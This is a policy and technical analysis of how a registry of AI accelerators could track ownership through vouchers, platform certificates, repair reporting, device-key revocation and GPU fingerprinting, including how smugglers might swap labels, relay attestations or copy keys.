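Makers of network equipment and smart devices have a related problem. When someone first switches on a new device, it needs a way to identify whose commands to accept, and it may have passed through several resellers by then. Two standards solve this with digital documents called vouchers, but their voucher designs differ.

The IETF published the first version of its voucher standard, RFC 8366, in 2018. *A Voucher Artifact for Onboarding Protocols* (Watsen, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) will replace it and is awaiting publication. The manufacturer, or a service acting for it, signs a voucher that contains the device's serial number and the owner's certificate or public key. The device already trusts the manufacturer, so it accepts the voucher and from then on takes its configuration only from that owner.

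The manufacturer's service also logs who has claimed each device, but a logged claim doesn't always show ownership. The service can issue the most basic type of voucher to anyone who asks, without checking who bought the device, and leave the owner to look through the log for strangers. A stricter type requires the manufacturer to verify the owner first. The stricter type would suit an accelerator registry better, but the manufacturer would have to be told about every resale.

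Watsen and colleagues also warn that two assembly lines that simply count upward can give the same serial number to different products, as can two manufacturers that share a voucher service. They therefore identify a device by both its serial number and the authority that issued its certificate. Board serial numbers, unlike fingerprints, can have the same problem, so an ownership filing should give the manufacturer's name next to them.

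The second standard is closer to what a registry needs. In FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard* (2026), an industry specification, the voucher passes from owner to owner while the device stays in its box:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a hash of its own public key in the device and creates a voucher.
2. The first buyer sends the manufacturer a public key. The manufacturer signs it and adds it to the voucher.
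3. Each buyer does the same for the next one.
4. The final owner switches the device on. The device looks up the owner's network address on a meeting-point server and connects.
5. The owner proves possession of the secret key that matches the last entry in the voucher, and the device proves its own identity with its attestation key.
6. The device replaces its old ownership credentials with new ones, ready for a later resale.

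Secure Device Onboard's *Detailed protocol description*, which documents an earlier version of the design, shows how the entries build on each other. In simplified form:

entry *n* = Sign(secret key of owner *n* − 1; public key of owner *n*, other data)

Each owner can therefore sign the device over only to the next owner in the chain. The voucher includes the device's certificate, so a buyer knows which key to expect before opening the box. Companies along the way can also add their own data, such as details about quality or storage (FIDO Alliance, 2023). A distributor can't verify the voucher without an independent source for the manufacturer's public key, but the final owner can check it against the device itself. *go fdo*, open-source software for the standard, already has options for extending a voucher at resale.

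This design handles boxed goods better than any available alternative. It also lets a large company keep the owner key at head office and give each site a certificate to act on its behalf. A cloud company, for example, could let staff in ten countries sign for deliveries.

The FIDO Alliance notes that the "Owner" in its protocol may or may not be the legal owner, so the protocol alone cannot show who legally owns a device. The Alliance also expects companies to change their keys over time to obscure their identity, which would defeat a registry. A government would have to require each company to use a key registered under its real name.

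The design also depends on buyers being unable to set up the device without a complete voucher, which is why sellers pass the voucher on. An H100 works for anyone who installs it, so a registry for today's accelerators would need some other incentive, such as a warranty that covers only chips with a complete record.

A future accelerator could enforce the rule itself. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes how a security chip with an open design stores its owner's public keys. Either the previous owner or the company that made the silicon signs a message endorsing the next owner, and the chip checks the signature. An accelerator built this way could include its owner's key in each attestation. It would also have some of the risks of a remote switch, since a mistaken or malicious transfer could lock out the real owner.

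### Platform certificates

A registry also needs to know which accelerators are in which server. Server builders already have a format for this, the platform certificate, which is a signed list of a computer's components. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM security chip, sets out the fields in its *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020). The builder must give the type, manufacturer and model of each component listed, and may add a serial number. The certificate also refers to the key certificate of the server's TPM, so it can't simply be moved to another machine.

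If a reseller later adds two accelerators, it can issue a delta certificate, which lists only the changes and marks each component as added, modified or removed. According to the Trusted Computing Group, any company can issue either kind of certificate under the current version, from January 2026. The checker decides which issuers to trust.

Some companies already use the format. Intel signs a unique certificate for each platform and compares that platform's components with a snapshot taken at the factory. NIST, the US standards agency, ran a demonstration that included Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers and each company's tool for verifying components.

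Platform certificates could largely replace the hand-made table that converts chassis numbers into device keys. However, the 2020 fields do not include an owner, so someone else has to record who has the machine. A component's serial number listed in the certificate may also be only a copy of the unsigned number in the board's memory.

The platform certificate format already lets a builder link a component to that component's own certificate. According to the *Glossary* for paccor, a US National Security Agency tool for making platform certificates, a component's entry can also include "cryptographic references". A builder could probably use one of these fields to record each accelerator's device certificate or fingerprint, which it can collect during the test before shipping.

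That would help most with boxed goods. The 2020 profile requires any serial number for the whole machine to be visible to customers. A distributor could scan the number on an unopened server, look up its certificate, and copy eight fingerprints into the filing without switching anything on.

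## Repairs, chip swaps and relabelled boards

The fingerprints a distributor copies from a platform certificate are correct only if nobody has changed the server since its builder tested it. When accelerators fail, technicians move, repair or replace them. A smuggler can make some of the same changes, so a registry's operators need to know how each change affects the records and how often it happens for innocent reasons.

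### Five changes and their traces

Suppose a filing lists an H100 with device key fingerprint F1 and board serial number B1, in a server with chassis number C1. An inspector can read the label on the board, the serial number stored in the board's memory, and the fingerprint of the key that signed the device's reply.

The easiest change is to move the label, as prosecutors say Sun did with server stickers. A dummy given the B1 label has no stored serial number and cannot sign. Another genuine H100 given that label still has its own number, B2, in memory, and its key has the fingerprint F2. In both cases, a warehouse worker who scans the label finds B1 in the filing. Comparing the label with the stored number will usually reveal the change, and comparing the key with the filing will reveal it even if someone has altered the stored number.

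Labels can also wear off without anyone moving them. Some owners of RTX 5090 gaming cards say Nvidia refused their warranty claims because the serial number on the bracket was unreadable (Liu, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly denies RTX 5090 warranty over faded serial number*). A filing rule that relied on printed serial numbers would have the same problem with older boards.

Moving a whole board to another server changes much less. In an eight-GPU server of the usual design, each H100 is a module held to the baseboard by four screws, as Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module* shows. Removing it takes two people and a lift that can hold 181 kilograms, mainly because they must first pull out the whole GPU section. In its new server, the module still has the label B1, the stored number B1 and the key F1, and only the chassis number is wrong. A filing that listed only chassis numbers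 would show no change, even though an accelerator had left the building.

A technician may also swap two modules within a server to find out whether a fault is in the GPU or the socket. That changes only the modules' position numbers. But the baseboard is a separate part, and replacing it would make eight entries out of date at once if the filing used the baseboard's serial number.

In the third case, someone has removed a package and mounted it on a different board. The label and the stored number are now both B2, while the key is still F1. If the register contains both B2 and F1, an inspector who looks up only one of them finds a valid entry. The inspector has to look up both to see that they are in different rows. Board B1 still has its label and stored number, so in a box it would pass a scan even though it has no processor.

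Someone might instead change the stored serial number from B1 to B2 and leave the package where it is. The label will then not match the stored number, unless the same person has replaced the label too. If they have, the inspector sees key F1 with serial number B2, as in the previous case. The records show that the pairing has changed but not how, so someone has to examine the board or find a repair report.

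A repairer could also move F1 to a new board and give that board the old number, perhaps to keep a customer's inventory tidy. Everything would then match, so no comparison would reveal the repair. This does little harm, because the registered owner still has the part that does the computing. Putting a different package on board B1 is much worse, because the label and stored number still match the filing and only the key is wrong.

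Last, Nvidia might replace the accelerator under warranty. The new module has its own label, stored number and key, which match one another but not the filing. A thief who took F1 and left another genuine H100 in its place would produce the same records. To tell the two cases apart, the inspector needs Nvidia's list of replacements and returns.

| Change | Label | Stored serial | Key | Filing | Comparison that reveals it |
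|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label moved to another H100 | B1 | B2 | F2 | F1, B1 | Label with stored serial, or key with filing |
| Label moved to a dummy | B1 | None | None | F1, B1 | Any request for a signed reply |
| Whole board moved to another server | B1 | B1 | F1 | F1, B1, C1 | Chassis number with filing |
| Package mounted on a different board | B2 | B2 | F1 | F1, B1 | Key and serial together with filing |
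| Stored serial changed | B1 | B2 | F1 | F1, B1 | Label with stored serial |
| Stored serial and label both changed | B2 | B2 | F1 | F1, B1 | Key and serial together with filing |
| Warranty replacement | B3 | B3 | F3 | F1, B1 until someone updates it | Key with filing, then the manufacturer's return records |

### Chips and boards that part company

How often packages move between boards depends a lot on the type of GPU. For data-centre accelerators, the best account is BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story from July, which reports that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, mostly H100s and A100s. One firm, which had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years and moved into AI chips in late 2024, was repairing up to 500 a month. Another could handle up to 200 a month, so the two together could repair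 up to 8,400 a year.

Demand for repairs exists because Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, and some of these chips have run around the clock for years. The larger firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, while the other charged about a tenth of the original price.

According to BNN Bloomberg, the work includes diagnosing and repairing faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replacing broken parts. The story does not mention moving a package to another board, but a repairer with one H100 whose board is ruined and another whose processor is dead would have an obvious reason to do so. The evidence shows that the businesses, customers and spare parts exist, but not how many H100s are now on boards they did not come with.

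Chip swaps have been documented in gaming cards. In late 2023, around the time the United States banned exports of the RTX 4090 to China, Chinese factories were taking the cards apart to make AI hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes leaked photographs of pallets of cards from brands such as Gainward and Palit. Wccftech's *Chinese factories dismantling thousands of Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 gaming GPUs* explains that workers moved the GPU and memory from each board to a new one designed for the purpose. The new coolers took up two slots in a computer instead of three or four, so more cards fitted in a server.

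The factories had no use for the old boards. TechPowerUp reported that boards and coolers without the GPU or memory were reaching Chinese resellers in large numbers at very low prices. Anyone could buy boards with genuine labels and no processor.

The practice continued with the next generation. Khan's *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090* describes a Chinese company moving that card's GPU and memory to custom boards for AI servers in 2025. The new board may not resemble the original. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* covers an RTX 4090 with twice the normal memory on a board that looked like a previous-generation design, so an inspector who identified the card by its board would probably have got the generation wrong.

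The Chip Security Act's register would probably exclude these gaming cards, but they show that factories can transplant GPUs by the thousand. An H100 is worth far more than a gaming card, so the incentive to transplant one is greater, but spare H100 boards are probably much harder to find.

### One warranty replacement, step by step

Outside China, a failed accelerator usually goes back to its maker. BNN Bloomberg's sources say the warranty normally lasts three years and that Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU rather than repairing it for the customer.

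Repair paperwork starts by identifying the faulty board. Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU (Slot) with Nvidia-SMI* tells technicians they can find the card by its UUID or serial number, and that the serial number is easier to search for. Nvidia requires a return number for every part sent back from its own H100 servers, and customers may fit only the replacement it supplies. Nvidia therefore already has a record linking the old part to the new one, and could send that record to a registry.

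The table follows one H100 in a server that belongs to the invented company Example Cloud. The dates are invented too.

| Date | Event | Entry in the register |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | GPU F1 fails. Example Cloud collects a last signed reply if the chip can still give one, and requests a return number | F1: faulty |
| 5 March | Nvidia ships a new module with key F9 and board serial B9 | F9: replacement for F1, in transit |
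| 9 March | A technician swaps the modules, and Example Cloud challenges all eight GPUs | F9: checked. F1: removed, awaiting return |
| 23 March | Nvidia receives the failed module | F1: held by Nvidia |
| 20 April | Nvidia decides whether to repair the module or destroy it | F1: back in stock, or closed |

From 5 to 23 March, the register lists nine accelerators for a server with eight sockets. Software that only counted chips would report a surplus, so each row needs a status as well as an owner.

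The register should close F1's entry only when the chip is destroyed, not when the technician removes it. If Nvidia repairs the chip and sends it to a customer in Japan six months later, a closed entry would make an honest customer appear to be running scrapped hardware. Nvidia may also have mounted the package on a new board during the repair, in which case F1 would come back with a different serial number.

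The failed part may also never arrive. The courier might lose it, or a smuggler could report a working H100 as broken, sell it and blame the courier. Nvidia has a good reason to chase missing returns under warranty because it has already supplied a free replacement. After the warranty ends, nobody sends a replacement or asks for the old part. A registry could require owners to account for any chip that has been "awaiting return" for more than 60 days, and could subject out-of-warranty failures to the same checks as scrapped chips.

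One fault can retire the keys of several accelerators if the repair replaces a whole tray or board. In *Nvidia DGX A100 8 GPU*, a forum thread about an older A100 server, a contributor had never heard of a single GPU failing but said that when the whole GPU tray fails, Nvidia sends a technician with a new tray and the old one is sent back. If the new tray includes GPUs, the server gets eight new accelerators, even if seven of the old ones still worked. Newer servers allow smaller repairs, and Dell's instructions for one of its models cover replacing a single H100. But if one GPU fails on a two-GPU GB200 board, replacing the board also retires the working one.

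Other failed chips stay in their racks. In Prometheus, Meta's giant cluster in Ohio, more than 11 per cent of the accelerators have failed or sit idle as spares, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian article that cites The Register and Meta. The idle chips could still sign a reply, but some of the failed ones probably could not. An inspector would have to record the chips that can't sign as filed but not seen, then find them in the racks and read their labels.

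### How many changes to expect from 100,000 accelerators

A registry has to process these changes in large numbers. Companies rarely publish how many accelerators they replace, but some publish how often hardware and software problems interrupt their work.

The newest figure is from Prometheus, where Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Prometheus*, report one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours while training Meta's latest models, improving to more than 54,000 after firmware fixes. For a fleet of 100,000 running all year, that gives

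100,000 × 8,760 hours / 54,000 ≈ 16,200 interruptions a year.

Three other sources allow the same calculation. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count for Llama 3, a language model Meta trained on H100s. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of data from two older Meta clusters of A100s. The conversions assume eight GPUs per server.

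| Source | Published rate | Interruptions or failures a year for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 10,500 |
| Lee and colleagues | 1 per 54,000 GPU-hours | 16,200 |
| *From Detection to Recovery*, on Llama 3 | 419 in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs | 17,300 |
| Kokolis and colleagues | 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 servers per day | 11,400 to 79,800 |

The wide range in the last row comes from a single cluster at different times, and software and networking problems caused some of the peaks. Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 a year, nearly three times what their measured rate implies.

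In Salpekar and colleagues' breakdown, about 32 per cent of interruptions involved the GPU's memory, computing circuits or other parts. The rest were due to disks, cables, software, maintenance and other causes. Applying the GPU share to their measured interruption rate gives 3,300 GPU problems a year. Applying it to the rate from Prometheus gives 5,100, assuming that the newer hardware fails in a similar pattern.

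Even when the problem is in the GPU, operators often don't replace it. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied a US research system with 1,168 GPUs. They describe an error in a GPU's control processor that took a server offline for 23 hours, until a reboot fixed it. The GPUs can also use spare rows of memory in place of faulty ones, and the operators replace a GPU only if this repair fails repeatedly.

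A single bad machine can also cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from wrong calculations to just seven servers.

Other evidence points to more repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. If the percentage refers to servers, that is 3,000 to 7,500 failed servers a year in a fleet this size. Chinese repair firms told BNN Bloomberg that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which would mean 20,000 to 50,000 repairs a year. But these firms repair heavily used chips that have no official support.

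A reasonable planning figure is 1,000 to 5,000 replacements a year, or 3 to 14 a day. This is a judgement, because none of these sources counts replacements directly, and the number could change quickly. Nvidia paid $894 million in warranty claims in 2025, up from $81 million in 2024, according to Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026). More than half of the 2025 total came in the last quarter. The total covers all of Nvidia's products, and higher sales and more expensive repairs explain part of the rise, so it can't be reliably converted into a number of accelerators.

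### False alarms

If nobody updates a board-based record, each replacement causes two discrepancies: a filed serial number disappears and an unfiled one appears. The fleet would therefore generate 2,000 to 10,000 false alarms a year.

Warranty returns are no reason to prefer device keys over board serial numbers, or the reverse. A replacement module has a new key and a new serial number, so either kind of record would generate as many false alarms. Repairs that keep the package but change the board would raise false alarms only in a board-based record. If there were a tenth as many of these repairs as warranty returns, or 100 to 500 a year, they would add 200 to 1,000 false alarms. Where Nvidia swaps whole modules, such repairs should mostly happen in its own workshops, so the number at data centres may be lower still.

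Filing by chassis would produce more errors. If technicians replaced the chassis of 1 per cent of the fleet's 12,500 servers and moved the boards into the new ones, 1,000 entries would be wrong.

The speed of reporting matters more than the choice of identifier. If owners updated the register once a year, 1,000 to 5,000 replacements would be missing from it just before each update. If they had seven days to report each replacement, only about 20 to 100 would be missing at any time, and an inspector could look into all of them.

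Prompt reporting also makes it harder to hide theft among the repairs. Suppose a company normally replaces 3,000 accelerators a year, and someone there diverts 500 working ones and reports them as failed. A total of 3,500 reported failures would not look odd. But Nvidia would have received only 3,000 failed modules, and the register could identify the other 500 by their keys.

### Reporting every change of pairing

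A record based on the device key remains valid when the chip moves to another board, but the key can't be checked while the device is in a closed box. Board serial numbers are easy to scan, but a record based on them can lose track of a chip that is moved. Listing both identifiers in one row fixes this only if the row stays up to date, so the register needs a rule for repairs as well as sales. Whenever a registered device key gets a different board serial number, or a registered board gets a different key, whoever did the work must report the old pair, the new pair, the date, the owner and what happened to any part left over.

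With such a rule, scanning the label is a useful first check, because warehouse staff can tell from the serial number which key to expect. The rule also covers leftover boards. When a package moves from B1 to B2, the register lists B1 as having no processor, so a box that arrives with B1's label should attract attention.

For warranty replacements, the manufacturer could file the report automatically, since it assigned both pairs. Independent repairers would have more to do, but they already have to run an accelerator to test their work, and a script could collect the signed reply and the stored serial number during that test. The larger Shenzhen firm has a test room with space for 256 servers. Even if each report took ten minutes by hand, 5,000 reports a year would take about 830 hours, less than half of one full-time job, for a fleet worth billions of dollars.

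The cost is therefore low, but a small repair shop could object for other reasons. It would need an account with the registry under its legal name, and its reports would reveal its customers. If only repairers approved by Nvidia could file, the rule would give Nvidia control of the repair market. It would be fairer to accept a report from any identified repairer as long as the owner signs it too.

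The rule should exempt repairs that do not affect the pair, such as replacing fans or a power supply. But a damaged heat sink could lead to a new module and a new key, because Lenovo treats the GPU and its heat sink as one part and tells technicians not to separate them.

The board serial number in each pair must be taken on trust, because the GPU's signed reply doesn't include it. A dishonest repairer could report a false one, so inspectors would have to check some repaired boards against the reports.

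The repair shops in China are unlikely to report anything, since their customers' chips are not supposed to be in the country. BNN Bloomberg's sources would not give their names. If one of those H100s is later offered for sale elsewhere, on a mismatched board with no repair report, the buyer has good reason to ask where it has been, and the register would still show the last owner who signed for it.

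Inspectors could also check whether the number of replacement reports is plausible. A company with 100,000 accelerators can expect to file several a day. If it files none in a year, it is probably not reporting its replacements. If it files 15,000 in a year, an inspector should ask to see the failed parts or proof of their return.

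## Device keys that are copied, borrowed or revoked

Every check described so far assumes that each device key exists in exactly one chip. If a second device has the same key, a valid signature no longer shows which device produced it, and the filing no longer identifies one piece of hardware. A smuggler could send the real chip to China and keep a copy of its key to pass inspections.

### Copies and relays

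A copied key is one that someone has taken out of a chip and put in another device, which can then sign as that chip. The other device can be an ordinary computer, because computing signatures doesn't require an accelerator.

In a borrowed attestation, the key stays in the genuine chip. The machine under test forwards the inspector's challenge to that chip over a network and presents the chip's reply as its own. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) uses the term "Proxy/Relay attacks" for attacks in which the evidence comes from a different machine than the checker believes.

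Unlike a copied key, a relay requires the genuine chip to be switched on and connected whenever an inspector might call, and it requires a separate genuine chip for each fingerprint in the filing. A company with 900 chips can't use relays to pass for one with 1,000, but it can hide where the 900 are. A copied key keeps working after the original chip has been unplugged or destroyed.

An inspector in the room can stop a relay by cutting the server's outside connections and sending the challenge from a laptop, but this does not help if the key has been copied.

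### What has leaked so far

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access could take attestation keys from recent Intel server processors and other secret keys from the protected memory of recent AMD ones, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* and Sakurai. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reported extracting the root secret of an older generation of AMD processors with software alone. But nobody appears to have publicly extracted an accelerator's own device key.

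The 2025 work affected Nvidia's GPUs indirectly. The GPUs' confidential computing depends on the server processor to protect the virtual machine that talks to the GPU, and the researchers said in SecurityWeek that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation". The attack is closer to borrowing a key than to copying one, because the GPU's key stayed in the GPU.

Both processor makers responded on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. In December 2025, however, AMD released firmware updates for a separate problem that also required physical access, even though it considered that problem out of scope too (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code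 Execution*).

Nvidia similarly says in a white paper, cited in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), that its confidential computing is not designed to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. Tee and Happel treat extracting a GPU's key as a possibility, not as something that has happened.

This position is reasonable for a product that protects a hospital's data in a guarded data centre, but much less so for a registry, because the chip's owner may be the person trying to cheat and can keep the chip in a private workshop for months.

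### One key at two sites

The B200 in the sample record, which Example Leasing owns and Example Cloud runs in Kuala Lumpur, has the device key K1. In this example, a valid reply signed with K1 arrives from Kuala Lumpur at 09:00 UTC on 9 September 2027. Another arrives at 11:30 UTC from Warsaw, where the invented company Sample Compute has just installed some second-hand servers. The cities are about 9,000 kilometres apart, so nobody could have moved the chip between them in two and a half hours.

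Neither site's own check would reveal a duplicate. The matching rule gives "matched" in Kuala Lumpur and "key owned by someone else" in Warsaw, but the Warsaw result could also come from an unreported sale. To notice the conflict, the record-keeper has to pool replies from all sites and look for any key that appears in two places within less time than it would take to move a chip between them.

The record-keeper then has to decide which entries to doubt. The companies' signatures still count, so Example Leasing did accept responsibility for the chip on 14 May. The "checked" mark from 2 June is now doubtful, because the reply behind it could have come from a copy or a relay. Every later reply signed with K1 is doubtful for the same reason. Other chips may be affected too. If copying the key took physical work, the likely candidates are chips handled by the same parties, such as a repair shop.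 If a software flaw exposed the key, every chip with that flaw is suspect.

Inspectors should visit both sites at the same time, cut both machines off from outside networks and challenge them again.

| Kuala Lumpur replies | Warsaw replies | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Two devices hold K1, so someone has copied it |
| Yes | No | The Warsaw machine was relaying challenges |
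| No | Yes | The Kuala Lumpur machine was relaying challenges |
| No | No | The device with K1 is somewhere else |

A machine can also fail to reply because of a fault, and a relay can lead to a copy of the key on a third computer. To check for such a copy, the inspectors could switch off the Kuala Lumpur chip and reconnect the Warsaw machine. If valid replies from Warsaw resume, a device other than the Kuala Lumpur chip has the key.

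If both machines reply, a laboratory can read the ECIDs, probably with Nvidia's help, and compare them with the opening entry. The package with the dies from lot 48213 is the original. The inspection may also find signs that someone has opened a package. It probably can't show when someone copied the key or how many other copies exist, because a copy of the key is just a number.

This case was easy to detect because the Warsaw company let its machine answer the registry. A careful smuggler would run the genuine chip in a data centre where it never answered any registry, and use the copied key to answer from the registered site. The record-keeper would receive one reply per key, from the right company and place. The genuine chip would work normally, since training an AI model doesn't require attestation. In principle, one ordinary computer with 1,000 copied keys could answer for 1,000 missing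 accelerators, and only someone who inspected the hardware or tested what it can do would notice.

### What revocation does

Nvidia issues the certificates for its devices, so only Nvidia can revoke them. A record-keeper can mark its own entry as suspect, and an owner can withdraw its statements about a chip. Sakurai proposes that organisations sign certificates for the processors they manage, partly because they could revoke the certificates themselves when they sell a machine or find that it has been compromised, rather than wait for the processor's maker, which may take time to act on a report.

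An owner's certificate like this protects an honest company from outsiders who pass off their machines as the company's. It would not expose a company that relays challenges to its own hidden chips, and Sakurai's design explicitly leaves dishonest or careless owners out of scope.

A checker learns about a revocation by asking Nvidia's server through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Nvidia lists three answers, and adds a reason if it has revoked the certificate:

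| Answer | Meaning | What a record-keeper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Nvidia has not revoked the certificate | Continue with the other checks |
| Revoked, with the reason "hold" | Nvidia has suspended the certificate | Keep the entry open and find out why |
| Revoked, with another reason | Nvidia has withdrawn the certificate | Stop accepting the key and inspect the chip |
| Unknown | The server can't vouch for the certificate either way | Ask again, then ask Nvidia |

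The result also shows whether the answer is fresh, so an owner can't replay a "good" answer from before the revocation. But its listed fields don't include the revocation date. The record-keeper should log every answer, because one from before the key was copied may still be reliable evidence.

A hold is the right first step for K1, since under the usual certificate standard the issuer can lift it. Full revocation would be premature while the problem might still be a relay. If it is a relay, K1 is still safe inside its chip, and revoking it would remove the best means of identifying that chip.

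The remedy depends on which key leaked. If an attestation key is stolen, a firmware update can replace it, and the record-keeper can then refuse reports from the old firmware. No update can replace a stolen device key, and anyone with a copy can use it to certify new attestation keys.

### The innocent owner and the replacement identity

Example Leasing may have done nothing wrong, since someone could have copied K1 before the company bought the chip. But the status check can't distinguish the original from the copy, so revoking K1 makes both fail.

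A B200 whose key has been revoked would still run, but it could no longer prove its identity remotely. An inspector would have to check it in person, using its ECIDs and board serial number. Customers who need confidential computing would probably refuse it, and its resale value would fall. The register should have a status such as "key revoked, hardware inspected", so that the owner is not treated like someone whose chip has disappeared.

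Giving a chip a new identity after its key, K1, has been copied is difficult. Nvidia could issue another certificate for K1, but whoever copied the key could use that certificate too. Unless the chip has a spare secret that Nvidia can activate, the practical solution is to replace the module.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular machine with Intel server processors belongs to a named owner. When the machine changes hands, the draft recommends a factory reset that gives it a new identifier, so the previous owner's statements no longer match it. Individual statements can't be revoked, so the reset and the expiry date are important. Intel's tool sets the expiry at five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods.

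For a chip registry, a reset like this would be both useful and dangerous. It would give an innocent owner a clean identity, but would also let a smuggler shed a chip's history unless someone recorded the link between the old identifier and the new one. If a replacement key is K2, the two entries might look like this:

| Field | Old entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | K1 | K2 |
| Status | Revoked: key copied | Active |
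| Link | Replaced by K2 | Replaces K1, with the hash of K1's last entry |
| ECIDs | As recorded at the factory | The same if the chip was reset, new if the module was replaced |
| Evidence | Inspection report | Manufacturer's reset or return record |
| Signatures | Manufacturer and owner | Manufacturer and owner |

The old entry must stay in the register, since the copy of K1 may turn up years later. The manufacturer must not treat a K1 signature as proof that a request comes from the owner, because the copier can sign with K1 too, so somebody has to examine the hardware. An automatic service may also reject the owner's request. Intel's registration service for server platforms accepts only genuine, unrevoked platforms, which is sensible in general but would exclude this owner.

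### Leaks at the factory or certificate authority

Copying keys one chip at a time would be slow if each copy took laboratory work, but a leak at the manufacturer could expose thousands of keys at once.

A thief might steal the device keys. Sakurai notes that makers of server processors know either each chip's attestation key or the secret used to derive it. Nvidia has not published whether it keeps a record of the secrets it burns into its GPUs. If it does, a thief who stole that record could perfectly copy the identity of every chip in it without touching the chips.

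A thief might instead steal the key of a signing authority, such as the provisioner that certifies individual GPUs. This would not reveal any existing device key, but the thief could invent new keys and certify them as belonging to genuine Nvidia chips. A register of chips made would be a good defence, because an invented key has no opening entry and the matching rule would return "unknown key" even though every signature is valid. The defence is weaker for chips older than the register, because their genuine keys would also return "unknown key".

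Revoking the authority's certificate would stop the forgeries but also invalidate the certificates of genuine chips under it. Suppose a provisioner has certified 200,000 GPUs and a thief has used its signing key to forge 50 more certificates. After revocation, all 200,050 fail the standard check. A record-keeper with a dated list of the real fingerprints could keep accepting those and reject the rest, provided the list was complete before the theft. If the thief had stolen the device keys instead, the list would not help, because the copies would have the same fingerprints as the originals.

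Manufacturers can limit the damage. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules, which are built to use a key without releasing it, and uses it only to sign one key per processor family. Bronk and colleagues suggest that the issuer of ownership statements use a separate authority for each fleet or batch, so that each revocation covers only one group. If Nvidia had one provisioner for every 10,000 GPUs, a leak would affect a twentieth as many chips as in the example.

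### Identifying the silicon itself

Another approach is to identify a chip by its physical variation. A physically unclonable function can turn this variation into a secret key each time the chip starts, so the key need not be stored in fuses while the power is off. This makes the key harder to extract, but it could still leak and be copied once the chip has computed it.

Software can identify a GPU without a secret key by measuring a pattern in how the hardware behaves. This pattern is also called a fingerprint, but it is different from the fingerprint of a device key. Tee and Happel make parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter and record the order of the updates. On 24 H200s, one run identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised this to 100 per cent.

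These results are promising, but the test was small. At the same 1.2 per cent failure rate for single runs, each round would misidentify 1,200 GPUs in a fleet of 100,000. The rate would probably be higher, because each GPU would have many more near matches. Even for paired runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to 98.5 per cent.

Other researchers measure how long each part of a GPU takes to reach its memory. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) reports telling two L40s apart with 100 per cent accuracy. The differences probably come from manufacturing variation and from which two of each chip's 144 computing units are switched off. If any two could be off, there would be only 10,296 possible patterns, so a large registry would have to rely mainly on manufacturing variation.

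Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, found that the timing pattern of an RTX 5090 stayed almost unchanged during six hours at full load. They also distinguished it from a different model of Blackwell GPU, which is easier than distinguishing two GPUs of the same model. They argue that a pattern like this would expose a relay, because the machine that replies would have the wrong pattern. I don't think a fixed pattern is enough, because, as Tee and Happel point out, an owner could record a single fingerprint and resend it later. Their method uses a new random seed for each check, so the result is different each time.

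The manufacturer or record-keeper must have tried the seeds on the chip before sale. For chips already in use, the first measurement might come from an impostor. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of just 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, would make a location check uncertain by about 4,350 kilometres.

Nobody has shown that these patterns survive years of use. Tee and Happel list transport, temperature and restarts among the conditions still to test. They also say that testing is needed on whether an attacker could simulate a chip quickly enough. Repairs need testing too, because Nvidia permanently disables faulty memory channels in some Hopper GPUs, which might change the timing.

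If the method holds up, it would distinguish machines that a device key can't, such as the two in the Kuala Lumpur case. Both could sign with K1, but only the original chip should produce the pattern recorded at the factory. For now, a fingerprint is best used as a second check on a suspicious key, with a physical inspection before anyone loses a certificate.

### Tamper-evident packaging

A seal or enclosure that shows damage when opened lets inspectors rely on an earlier inspection for longer, though it does not identify a chip. If an inspector matched eight keys to eight boards in March and the seal is intact in September, the same boards are probably still inside, and nobody has had the access needed for a physical attack on their keys.

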